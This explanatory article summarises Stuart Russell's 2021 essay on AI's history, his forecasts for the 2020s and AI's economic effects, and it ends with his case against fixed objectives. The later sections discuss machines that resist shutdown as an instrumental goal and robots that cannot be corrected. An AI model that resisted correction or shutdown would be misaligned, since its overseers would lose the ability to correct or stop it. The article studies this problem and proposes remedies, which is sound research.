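# Stuart Russell's essay "The history and future of AI" (Oxford Review of Economic Policy, 2021)

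## The essay, its account of AI's history and its forecast for the 2020s

*The history and future of AI* (2021) is a twelve-page essay by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*. Russell gives economists a short history of artificial intelligence (AI) and a forecast for the decade ahead. He also considers how AI as versatile as a person would affect the world economy and people's place in it. He argues that the usual way of building AI, in which engineers fix the machine's goal in advance, will work less and less well in the real world, and he proposes an alternative.

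Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. More than 1,500 universities use it. In 2016 he founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which works on keeping capable machines under human control.

The essay began as a keynote talk for a conference on machine learning and the British economy, which the Bank of England and two academic partners had planned for 25 and 26 March 2020. Because of Covid-19, the speakers recorded videos instead, as the Bank's David Bholat (2020) explained in his opening remarks, *The impact of machine learning and AI on the UK economy*. The Bank of England's conference page, *The impact of machine learning and AI on the UK economy* (2020), lists Russell's recording under the title the essay later took. Bholat and the economist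 Daniel Susskind introduced the resulting special issue, on AI and financial services, in *The assessment* (23 September 2021).

The argument long predates the talk. Russell told Luisa Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, that the first edition of the textbook, in 1994, closed with a chapter called "What if we succeed?" He assumed then that any danger was very far off and that researchers would find safeguards once they saw it coming. He began to take the question seriously only during a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) gave his answer at length, and the Oxford essay presents the same diagnosis and remedy to economists.

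The Oxford essay is behind a paywall, so the details here come from *If We Succeed* (2022), an open-access essay that Russell wrote for *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The two abstracts match almost sentence for sentence. The main difference is that Russell predicts an "enormous impact on the global economy and on human roles therein" in the Oxford abstract and an enormous impact on society in the *Daedalus* one. The full essays may still differ, so a detail from *Daedalus* is good evidence of what Russell thought at the time but weaker evidence of what he wrote in the Oxford essay.

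### The standard model

Russell writes that AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from the much older question of what it is rational to do. Aristotle held that people take their ends for granted and deliberate only about the easiest and best way to reach them. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty about how an action will turn out. He proposed weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest average.

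The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in the eighteenth century that we should average the worth of money to the person who holds it, which he called utility, rather than the money itself. A bet that is equally likely to double your wealth or halve it leaves you 25 per cent richer on average, so anyone who averages money should accept it. But on Bernoulli's formula every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, so the gain from doubling exactly cancels the loss from halving, and the bet leaves your average utility unchanged.

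John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, put these ideas on an axiomatic footing in 1944. They listed conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. One is transitivity: someone who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to water, must also prefer tea to water. They then proved that anyone who meets all the conditions acts as if maximising a single quantity:

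expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

When AI emerged as a field in the 1940s and 1950s, its researchers needed a definition of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thought, but the field settled on the economists' definition, under which a machine is more intelligent the better it chooses actions that should further its objectives. Russell calls building machines of this kind the **standard model** and summarizes it as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest."

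The objective can take several forms. A route planner starts with a destination and a cost for each stretch of road, and finds the cheapest sequence of turns. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and reward, starts with a reward function and a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It learns a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, that makes the expected value of

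r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

Other fields take the same approach. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an expected loss, operations researchers maximise rewards, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In each case people write down an objective and then take it as given when they optimise. Russell calls this standard model a mistake because people cannot write down everything they care about, so he is also criticising an assumption that his economist readers work with every day.

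His other central term is **general-purpose AI**, meaning AI that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where humans can. This includes work done by groups of humans, such as a whole company or laboratory. Russell does not place general-purpose AI on a single scale of machine IQ, because machines' abilities are too uneven. A search engine has an enormous memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans superbly but has almost no memory. He concludes that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. Machines will have passed people in many areas long before they are competent in all of them.

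### A history told by method

Russell organizes his history of AI more by technique than by date. The oldest established technique is combinatorial search, in which a program looks through possible sequences of actions for a good one. The number of sequences grows quickly with their length. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn, a chess program that looks six moves ahead faces about 729 million lines of play, so a good program explores only the promising ones. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a search program.

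Susskind (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, treats that match as the turning point in AI's history. Until then, he says, most researchers had been purists who tried to copy human anatomy, reasoning or rules, whereas Deep Blue's builders used processing power and data storage to make a machine that played in a fundamentally different way. Russell places the decisive choice about forty years earlier, when the field settled on achieving objectives as its test of intelligence. The two accounts are partly compatible, since researchers can agree on what counts as success and still hope to achieve it by imitating people.

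From around 1960, researchers found ways to store logical statements as data and have programs draw conclusions from them. Chip makers now routinely use this kind of automated reasoning to prove that a design is correct before they manufacture it.

Real evidence is often noisy or incomplete, and in the 1980s AI researchers turned to probability theory to handle it. Judea Pearl and others developed Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, so that a program can revise all its estimates when a new observation comes in. Probabilistic programming languages took this further by letting the modeller describe how the data might have arisen and leaving the inference to general-purpose software. Russell's example is the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its first version took a few minutes to write, and in operation it may handle hundreds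 of thousands of random variables at once. Russell, who forecasts a return to these languages, co-wrote one of the early papers on them.

Supervised learning works from labelled examples. For example, engineers supply emails that people have marked as spam or not spam, and the algorithm produces a rule for sorting new ones. Deep learning, the method that worked for images and other complicated data, adjusts the connection strengths in a many-layered neural network until its outputs match the labels. It greatly improved object recognition, speech recognition and machine translation. Russell also mentions GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which was trained to predict the next word in a text. He calls its ability to answer questions "intriguing" and immediately turns to the weaknesses of deep learning. The systems often failed on cases unlike their training data, relied on accidental patterns,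 and needed far more examples than a person does.

Economists and operations researchers were the first to study long sequences of decisions under uncertainty, but their algorithms could typically handle at most a million states. Reinforcement learning allowed AI researchers to tackle backgammon, with 10¹⁹ positions, and Go, with 10¹⁷⁰. AlphaGo, which combined reinforcement learning with search, beat the world Go champion Ke Jie in 2017.

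### What Russell expected of the 2020s

Part of the forecast extended existing trends. With modest advances in perception and dexterity, robots would move onto roads and into warehouses, farms, mines and wars. Language understanding might improve as much in the 2020s as image understanding had in the 2010s, which would make good personal assistants and automated tutors possible. Search engines would have read and, "in a shallow sense", understood almost everything people have written, and would answer questions instead of returning lists of links. Satellite images would let computers see every object on Earth larger than fifty centimetres, every day, weather permitting.

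Russell made a bolder forecast about method, though he warned that his view was "far from universally shared". He thought it likely that within ten years the field would move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which a single network learns the whole path from raw input to final output, and return to systems made of separate parts, each with a definite meaning, built on logic and probability. Deep learning would remain crucial for connecting these systems to raw perceptual data. In a self-driving car, for example, a network might turn camera images into statements such as "a cyclist, ten metres ahead, moving left", and a separate planner would use those statements to decide when to brake. Russell said that the self-driving company Waymo already worked this way.

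Several of Russell's reasons concern the weaknesses of neural networks. They fail on unfamiliar cases, and he thought these failures might end a flagship project such as the self-driving car and so discredit the approach. He also thought that circuits, the mathematical family to which neural networks belong, are poorly suited to representing general knowledge. For example, a program of a few lines can add numbers of any length because it repeats one step for each digit. A circuit of fixed size has no loop, so it can only add numbers up to some length.

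Russell also argues that explicit knowledge has practical advantages. Engineers can inspect a system that reasons with such knowledge, and they can replace one part without disturbing the others. They can improve it by telling it something instead of collecting many more examples. A learner that already knows a lot can also generalise soundly from a few cases. Russell points out that people learned all of science, a modular body of knowledge with well-defined meanings, from data, so he is not asking for a return to hand-written rules.

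He was equally sceptical that more data and computing power alone would produce general-purpose AI. Language systems of the time processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read, yet he found their understanding "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs in language, in decisions over long timescales and in the use of accumulated knowledge for further learning. Because the timing of breakthroughs can't be planned, he quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who guessed in 1977 that general-purpose AI would take "five to 500 years", and said that this remained true. He still saw no fundamental obstacle, and asked what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms can outperform the brain.

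### How the forecast looks at the end of 2026

Question answering arrived quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, within months of the *Daedalus* essay, and in 2024 Google began to place AI-written answers above its search results. The way it arrived is awkward for Russell, who favoured logic-based AI. His evidence that search engines were moving towards question answering was Google's Knowledge Graph, a logic-based store of five hundred billion explicit facts that answered more than a third of queries directly. ChatGPT instead descends from GPT-3 and is a very large network that was first trained to predict the next word.

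The forecast about automated tutors is harder to assess. In a podcast of February 2026, which Stellar Moments summarised in *Stuart Russell* (2026), Russell said that tutors at least as good as human ones are now technically feasible for schoolchildren. He said they are absent because it is hard to make money in education.

The change in method that Russell forecast in 2022 has not happened, though the decade it covers has about five years left. The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are large trained networks, and by 2026 Russell himself was complaining about the lack of change. He said in the same podcast that the field has worked almost exclusively on training circuits since 2012, and that he was surprised nearly everyone pursues the same strategy with trillions of dollars at stake. He compared the companies to someone who sees a working steam generator the size of a living room and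 decides to keep enlarging it until it is a gigawatt power station.

The flagship failure that Russell thought might discredit deep learning has not done so either. Yann LeCun, who pioneered the networks used for images, recalls in *Daedalus* that such networks were being used in automatic emergency braking within a few years. LeCun (2026) credits these braking systems, now mandatory in Europe, with a 40 per cent reduction in frontal collisions. This is evidence against Russell's expectation of a public failure. It is weaker evidence against his preferred design, because spotting an obstacle in a camera image is perceptual work, which he meant to leave to deep learning.

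Logic did come back, but in a role Russell had not predicted. In July 2024 the AI company Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step by the rules of logic. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

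Russell had imagined neural networks handling perception and logic handling reasoning, but in AlphaProof a network did much of the reasoning and Lean, a formal proof system, checked the results. He can still claim some credit, because he listed rigour and transparency among the advantages of explicit reasoning. Lean supplied both, so people can trust AlphaProof's proofs without trusting its network. This combination is easiest to use in mathematics, where a theorem can be stated exactly, and there is no equivalent of Lean for deciding whether a treatment suits a patient.

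Russell's own research has moved towards such combinations. His 2025 papers listed in the computer science bibliography dblp include *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, on extracting logical statements from a language model's internal activity. In another, *Diffusion on Syntax Trees*, a neural network builds programs by editing their grammatical structure.

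AlphaProof also bears on Russell's argument about circuits. He put that argument more sharply in the February podcast, calling programs "massively more expressive and capable than circuits" and the present paradigm "fundamentally impoverished". The first claim is right about a single pass through a network of fixed size. But a language model makes many passes, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, which gives it something like the loop that a circuit lacks. It can also write a program and have a computer run it. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, which is a programming language, so there the circuit produced the program. Russell could fairly answer that this method is roundabout and wasteful, but that is a weaker objection than the claim that circuits cannot express the knowledge.

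His claim about scale is the hardest to test because nobody has tried scale alone. Companies changed their methods while buying more data and computing power. In the podcast, Russell said that when the returns from larger language models diminished, the argument moved to reasoning models, which use more computing power to explore possible lines of reasoning. He rejected both versions. "I've never really bought into this scaling argument," he said before an AI summit in India, according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*. His counterexample was AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because its designers built physics and chemistry into the learning process. AlphaFold is a fair example of the value of prior knowledge, though it is also a deep neural network.

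Russell was wrong when he committed himself on timing. He told Damian Whitworth, for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), that language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up all the high-quality text. But developers already had reasoning models, which improve with more computing power per problem as well as with more text. Good text may well be running out, but models kept improving. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also worries about its dangers, judged this better when he called a stall in progress "a minority scenario" in *‘We could hit a wall’* (January 2026).

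Others share Russell's doubt that scale is enough, including some with good reason to believe in trained networks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the 2012 paper that set off the deep learning boom, divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling up to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Rich Sutton, who helped create reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and proposes agents that keep learning from their own experience. It is therefore possible to agree with Russell that something is missing without seeing a need to return to logic and probability.

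Russell's point about data has held up better. In the podcast he said that current systems might need four or five billion examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. This slightly understates what the systems can do, since a trained language model can often pick up a new task from a handful of examples in its instructions, but only after vast training. By Russell's definition, general-purpose AI must learn quickly wherever people can do well, and skill at olympiad problems does not show how quickly a system would learn an unfamiliar job.

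## What general-purpose AI would do to world income and to jobs

Russell bases his economic case for taking general-purpose AI seriously on one calculation. He estimates how much world output would have to grow to give everyone on Earth, sustainably, a living standard that people in a developed country would call respectable. He sets that level, "somewhat arbitrarily", at the 88th percentile in the United States. Output would then have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

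The workings are in his earlier book. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses figures for 2016: $100,000 a year for the 88th percentile and $10,133 for world output per head. The extra output comes to $674 trillion a year. To express it as a single sum he takes its net present value, the worth today of a stream of future income, with later income counted for less. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $105 next year counts as $100 now. If the same extra income X arrives every year for ever, and the discount rate is r, the total is

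X/(1 + r) + X/(1 + r)² + X/(1 + r)³ + … = X/r

and $674 trillion divided by 0.05 is about $13.5 quadrillion. The answer depends heavily on r. At 3 per cent the same income is worth about $22.5 quadrillion, and at 7 per cent about $9.6 quadrillion.

Russell calls this a ballpark figure, and it is a generous one. Divided among the 7.5 billion people of 2016, $750 trillion is $100,000 a year per person, or $400,000 for a family of four. American output per head was then about $58,000, and raising the whole world to that level would be worth roughly $7.2 quadrillion by the same method. The calculation also assumes an equal split, because if the average is $100,000, nobody can have more unless somebody else has less. And it attributes the entire gain to AI, which assumes that world output would otherwise stay at $76 trillion forever.

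These faults matter little for the use Russell makes of the number, which is to explain why companies and governments will keep pouring money into AI. When he wrote the book they were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, and a prize a hundred times smaller would still have dwarfed that. (An investor would also want to know how much of the prize AI's makers could keep, which is a different question.)

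Timing affects Russell's total more. It falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the extra income phases in over ten years, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. The last column below gives the steady growth each case would require, alongside the tenfold rise in world output per head between 1820 and 2010.

| Time taken to rise tenfold | Present value at 5 per cent | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.5 quadrillion | – |
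| 10 years | $9.4 quadrillion | about 26% |
| 20 years | $6.8 quadrillion | about 12% |
| 190 years (1820 to 2010) | – | about 1.2% |

The historical rise in world income depended on railways, electricity, telephones, computers and many other inventions. Russell thinks income could rise again without new inventions, because general-purpose AI would apply what people already know more effectively and on a larger scale. He compares this to the change in travel. In the seventeenth century, a return trip from Europe to Australia was a huge project that took years of planning and carried a high risk of death. Now it can be booked with a few taps on a phone. General-purpose AI would make everything else available as a service in the same way. Anyone who wanted a bridge, a better harvest or dinner for a hundred could call on software and robots with all the necessary skills, without assembling specialists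 and subcontractors.

Output per person has to rise, since the average human cannot consume more than the average human produces. Russell's example is a fleet of self-driving taxis. If ten people can run a thousand cars, each person supplies a hundred times as much transport as a driver does. But output per person also has to rise in the factory that makes the cars and the mines that supply the metal. Russell expects that it would, and points to iron-ore mines in northern Australia that already run almost without people.

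Russell concedes that companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology, and that economic incentives may sometimes slow its spread. He says land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. In the book he adds that only 1 per cent of people can ever be in the top 1 per cent, so people who need to outrank others will stay unhappy however rich they become. He also accepts that machines cannot speed up some kinds of research. To find out whether a drug cures a cancer in an animal, a scientist must either inject it and wait several weeks or run a simulation that depends on biology nobody has yet worked out.

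### The work that machines leave over

Growth economists object, more basically, that output is limited by the essential work machines cannot do. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers do such work, and machines come to do the other 80 jobs in unlimited quantity for almost nothing. If all 100 people move to the remaining work, the economy gets five times as much of it as before. Output can then rise at most fivefold, however good the machines become at everything else. Russell's tenfold rise would require that no more than 10 of every 100 workers did such work at the start.

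The ceiling is this low only because the example allows no substitution. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula. It concerns the capacity to do research, but the model behind it comes from the economics of growth, and the same arithmetic works for output:

largest possible rise = (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that machines can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and the formula holds when it is below 1. At σ = 0, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames for bicycles, and a human share of a fifth gives the ceiling of five. At σ = 0.5, the same share gives a ceiling of 25, and a tenfold rise is possible with people still doing almost a third of tasks. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure directly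 for an economy where machines do most of the work, because no such economy has ever existed.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a full model of this problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the result in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), AI that automates research could raise the growth rate, or even make it rise without limit, but an economy could also automate nearly everything and still grow slowly. Growth could stay slow because of what economists call a Baumol effect, in which some things become cheap and spending shifts towards the things that have not. Russell cites the 2017 paper in *Daedalus*, but only on the incentives that slow the spread of AI, and he leaves out the finding most awkward for him, that near-total automation could still bring slow growth.

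*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reproduces Pascual Restrepo's stricter definition of these bottleneck tasks. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit too. The paper applies this definition to physical work. If computing power is limited, a large but finite cost of automation can be enough to keep people in physical jobs. If computing power is unlimited, people keep those jobs only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated at any cost.

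Russell can answer that general-purpose AI, by definition, performs well wherever people can, so with good enough robots no such task would remain. Restrepo himself models a world in which machines eventually take over every bottleneck, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). The reply is fair, but it does not cover work that customers want a human to do. By Russell's own rule, the average person cannot consume more than the average person produces, so people cannot all enjoy ten times as many hours of one another's attention. He lists attention among the things that would become more expensive, and the more of their income people want to spend on it, the further the real gain falls short of tenfold.

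A bottleneck can also shrink. With fixed proportions, halving the human share doubles the ceiling. If machines halved that share every three years, the ceiling would rise by about 26 per cent a year, which is the growth rate that Russell's ten-year phase-in requires. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent growth model with the same feature, in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches a similar view of AI research from indirect evidence, but concedes that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold it back.

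### Why the growth estimates are so far apart

According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity very little, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so this is not quite a forecast of GDP. He lowers the figure to under 0.53 per cent because some tasks are hard for a machine to learn. Success in them depends on context, and there is no objective measure of a good result to learn from.

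The number is so small because of his method. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes the gain as depending on the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the saving in each. If AI cut costs by a tenth on tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy, for instance, the whole economy would gain half of one per cent. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group, estimates a somewhat larger gain, with American GDP 1.5 per cent higher by 2035.

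Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of growth reaching 30 per cent or more in a single year, which they call explosive, at about even by the end of the century. They argue that AI which can replace workers would let an economy increase its supply of labour through investment. At present an economy can reinvest its income in more machines, but it cannot build more people to work with them. With such AI, it could also invest its output in more workers, which would produce more output and more ideas, and those ideas would raise everyone's productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would then keep speeding up even if ideas become harder to find at the rate that economists have estimated for the United States.

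They also show that the conclusion can hold without any new ideas. They assume that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which at their hardware prices costs about $15,000 per digital worker. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could build such workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. The brain figure is only a best guess, and the result depends on software as efficient as the brain. But once the machines are good enough, the argument requires little else, and Russell's twenty-year phase-in would need less than half that growth rate.

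These forecasts differ mostly because forecasters disagree about what AI will be able to do. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out that most AI researchers expect machines with abilities as general as people's, while most economists do not. The low estimates are based only on recent models, such as GPT-4, released in 2023. On one test of ten mental abilities that O'Neill and colleagues cite, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and its 2025 successor scored 57 per cent.

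Acemoglu's estimate is therefore poor evidence against Russell, whose claim is about a technology that Acemoglu leaves out. It would be good evidence against anyone who expected GPT-4 to multiply world income. Economists who assume very capable AI disagree about how much bottlenecks would limit growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti hold that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. Erdil and Besiroglu also take regulation and bottlenecks such as land and energy seriously, but complain that people who raise these constraints seldom say how much growth they would still allow.

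### What people would do for a living

Bottlenecks slow growth but are good for wages. In the example with 100 workers, people do the only work that machines cannot, so they can charge a lot for it. If machines can do that work too, the number of workers no longer limits output, and workers lose their bargaining power.

The *Daedalus* essay mentions the "usurpation of human roles" in the economy only in passing. Russell makes his full argument about work in *Human Compatible*, where he first says that he is by no means qualified to give an opinion on a matter for economists. His example is house painting, with the width of the brush standing for the degree of automation. If the brush is one hair wide, painting a house takes thousands of years of labour and nobody employs painters. If it is ten centimetres wide, most homeowners can afford to have the house painted, and thousands of painters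 find work. Rollers and spray guns make painting cheaper still, but people only want so much of it, and employment starts to fall. Once one person can manage a hundred painting robots, hardly any painters are left.

Better technology can create or destroy jobs, depending on whether an industry has passed its peak in employment. Russell expects most industries to end up past it. The standard reply is that people who spend less on painting will spend more on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Russell answers that machines will do those new jobs too. People who can no longer sell physical labour can sell mental labour, but they may have no labour left to sell once machines can do that as well.

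Russell's historical evidence is mixed. Optimists point out that the number of bank tellers in the United States roughly doubled between 1970 and 2010 despite cash machines. Russell gives a good answer: the population grew by half in that time and the financial sector by over 400 per cent, and about 100,000 tellers lost their jobs in the next six years. He is less convincing when he quotes a newspaper's summary of work by David Autor and Anna Salomons, that over 40 years jobs fell in every industry that introduced technology to raise productivity. This counts each industry separately, so it doesn't show whether other industries added enough jobs to make up for the losses.

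Russell thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that within a few decades machines will do essentially all routine physical and mental labour more cheaply than people. Wages would then fall below the poverty line for anyone who could not compete for the remaining skilled jobs. He compares this to what happened to horses once mechanical transport cost less than their upkeep. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he asked how many of us would still have jobs if everyone on Earth had a cheerful twin willing to work for nothing, and answered, "I think the answer is zero."

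Zero is probably too low an estimate of the jobs that would remain. In *What will remain for people to do*, Daniel Susskind assumes that machines are better than people at every useful task. If machine time is scarce, he argues, it still makes sense to use machines where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Similarly, Lionel Messi should not give up football for knitting even if he is the fastest knitter in the world. The economist Cowen, in *Human life in a post AGI world*, relies on the same principle of comparative advantage when he predicts more leisure and no mass unemployment. In Russell's thought experiment, one twin each might well leave employers with work still to do, and jobs would disappear entirely only if employers never ran short of twins.

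But comparative advantage guarantees only that people will have something to do, and Susskind says the pay may not be enough to live on. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figure, an employer who could get an equally good digital worker for about $15,000 of computing power would not keep paying a person $50,000 a year for the same job. Russell's claim about wages is therefore much better supported than his claim about the number of jobs, and it matters more to people who live on their wages.

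Acemoglu and Restrepo object to treating any of this as fixed in advance. They argue that automation takes tasks away from workers, but the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage restores demand for labour. Which effect is larger depends partly on what companies choose to build. They warn in particular about "so-so automation", which displaces workers without making anything much cheaper and so creates little new demand elsewhere. Self-service checkouts seem to be an example, since the customer does much of the cashier's work. Acemoglu was among the more than 150 experts who took part in a project that Russell helped to launch in 2020. In one future they sketched, which follows this line of thought, society decides against excessive automation, rewards technology that increases demand for workers and, where necessary, taxes technology that does not.

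This advice fits present AI better than general-purpose AI. *The Novelty Bottleneck* suggests that directing AI systems and checking their work are new tasks of the kind Acemoglu has in mind, but a machine that could learn any task as quickly as a person could learn those too. Susskind also describes how economists once thought that machines could do only routine tasks, the ones people can spell out as explicit rules, until machines began doing other tasks as well. He now assumes that machines will keep taking on more tasks, gradually and in no predictable order. Cost still matters, however, and people continue to fold laundry because of the cost of robots that can do it better.

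So far, none of this amounts to a general shortage of work. In a Gresham College lecture, Susskind (2026) said that a lack of jobs is probably not the main challenge now or in the medium term, and that more education remains the best response. His view carries some weight because he has warned about technological unemployment for years. It also fits Russell's forecast, which was about the next few decades. In another lecture, Susskind (2026) says that if work did run short, society would need new ways to share income and for people to contribute, and many would lose a source of meaning.

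Russell thinks most people will want something useful to do even if they do not need the money. He expects them to move into work that only humans can do, or that customers prefer humans to do, such as therapy, tutoring, coaching and companionship. People know from experience what it is like to lose a parent or come bottom of the class, while a machine has to infer it. Susskind adds that people may value a thing because a person did it. Chess, for example, is more popular than it has been for decades, although no human can beat the best programs.

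Participants in Russell's project disagreed about whether paid work should survive. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) reports that some looked forward to a life of exploration and volunteering, usually with a universal basic income, a regular payment to every adult. Others saw such a payment as an admission that most people would have nothing of economic value to offer.

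Russell leans towards the second camp but sees a practical obstacle. Childcare is the kind of personal work he has in mind, but it pays badly, which he thinks is partly because nobody really knows how to do it well. Orthopaedic surgeons, by contrast, earn well because centuries of research have gone into mending bones and their training works. Russell wants a comparable science of how people flourish, with professions built on it, and he expects that to take decades.

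## Why Russell rejects fixed objectives, and what would replace them

A tenfold rise in income would be welcome only if the machines producing it did what people wanted. Russell argues that machines built on the standard model will not, and that they become more dangerous as they become more capable. His argument has three premises: machines will become more capable than people, people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a wrong objective will resist correction. If all three hold, people who keep building on the standard model will eventually lose control of what they build.

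### The case against the standard model

The first premise goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a radio talk from the same year in which Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Russell argues that humans have power over other species because of their intelligence, so anyone who builds something more intelligent has to explain how humans will keep power over it forever.

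Russell illustrates the second premise with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish, including his food and his family. The wish was clear but incomplete. In an October 2026 interview, reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell explained why this problem stayed hidden for so long. If a laboratory robot can only roll around the building, its makers can tell it to go to the lift or greet a visitor and foresee nearly everything that might go wrong. They can't do so once the machine can do many more things in a much larger world. Russell therefore accepts the standard model as a special case, suitable when the machine's scope is narrow enough for people to specify everything that matters.

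The third premise is the least obvious. Russell argues, against some others, that a machine would resist being switched off even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself, because survival is useful for almost any objective. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." If a robot's only objective is to deliver coffee, and someone might switch it off on the way, disabling the switch makes delivery more likely.

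Rewarding the robot for shutting down may not fix this. If the reward is too small, the robot still does better by resisting, and if it is too large, by getting itself switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that earlier attempts at such a fix could at best make the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *The shutdown problem* (2024) similarly contains three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this leaves them worse off in other ways. The argument applies only to machines that can foresee being switched off and do something about it, which a chess program cannot do.

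The danger Russell describes does not require a machine to become conscious and invent its own goals, because it comes from objectives that people put in. He adds that this is why, in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two.

### A machine that does not know what people want

Russell wants machines to pursue people's objectives instead of their own. Lecture slides from UC Davis set out his design as three principles: the machine's goal is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour provides the evidence. Russell counts commands, choices, inaction, the things people make and the institutions they live under as behaviour.

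The mathematical version is the **assistance game**. A human and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the human. To solve the game is to find a pair of strategies, one for each player, that makes the expected value of

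R(s₀, h₀, m₀; θ) + γR(s₁, h₁, m₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, h₂, m₂; θ) + …

as large as possible. Here s is the state of the world at each step, h is the human's action, m is the machine's, and γ is the discount factor.

Uncertainty about θ matters when the machine can learn more about θ, because simply averaging over the possible objectives and maximising the average ignores the value of that information. Russell accepts that averaging works if the machine can never learn any more.

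Assistance games grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes a person's behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. That method treats the person as acting alone. In an assistance game, the person knows the machine is there and can choose actions that teach it, and the machine can interpret those actions as teaching.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives a small example where the difference matters. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to make one of two Tetris shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks already stand one on top of the other. If the target is an L, the next block can go equally well on top or at the side, but for the other shape it has to go at the side. A robot that treats the person as working alone will count a side block as only two-to-one evidence for the other shape. If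 it started with a 75 per cent probability on the L, it still has 60 per cent afterwards, so it puts its own block on top and completes the L. If the person puts the block on top instead, the robot completes the L by adding the side block. Whenever the robot starts with a probability of more than two-thirds on the L, the person cannot stop it from completing the L.

A robot that treats the person's moves as signals avoids this problem. Someone who wanted the L could have shown it by building upwards, so a block placed to the side must mean they want the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal for a special class of games in which one move can fully reveal what the person wants. Their work is encouraging for Russell, but it also shows that a machine can be uncertain about human preferences, learn from human behaviour and still be impossible to correct.

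### Why an uncertain machine would accept an off switch

Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner decide. Assume to begin with that the owner knows what the action is worth to her and vetoes it only if it is bad. The expected values are:

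- act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- switch off: 0
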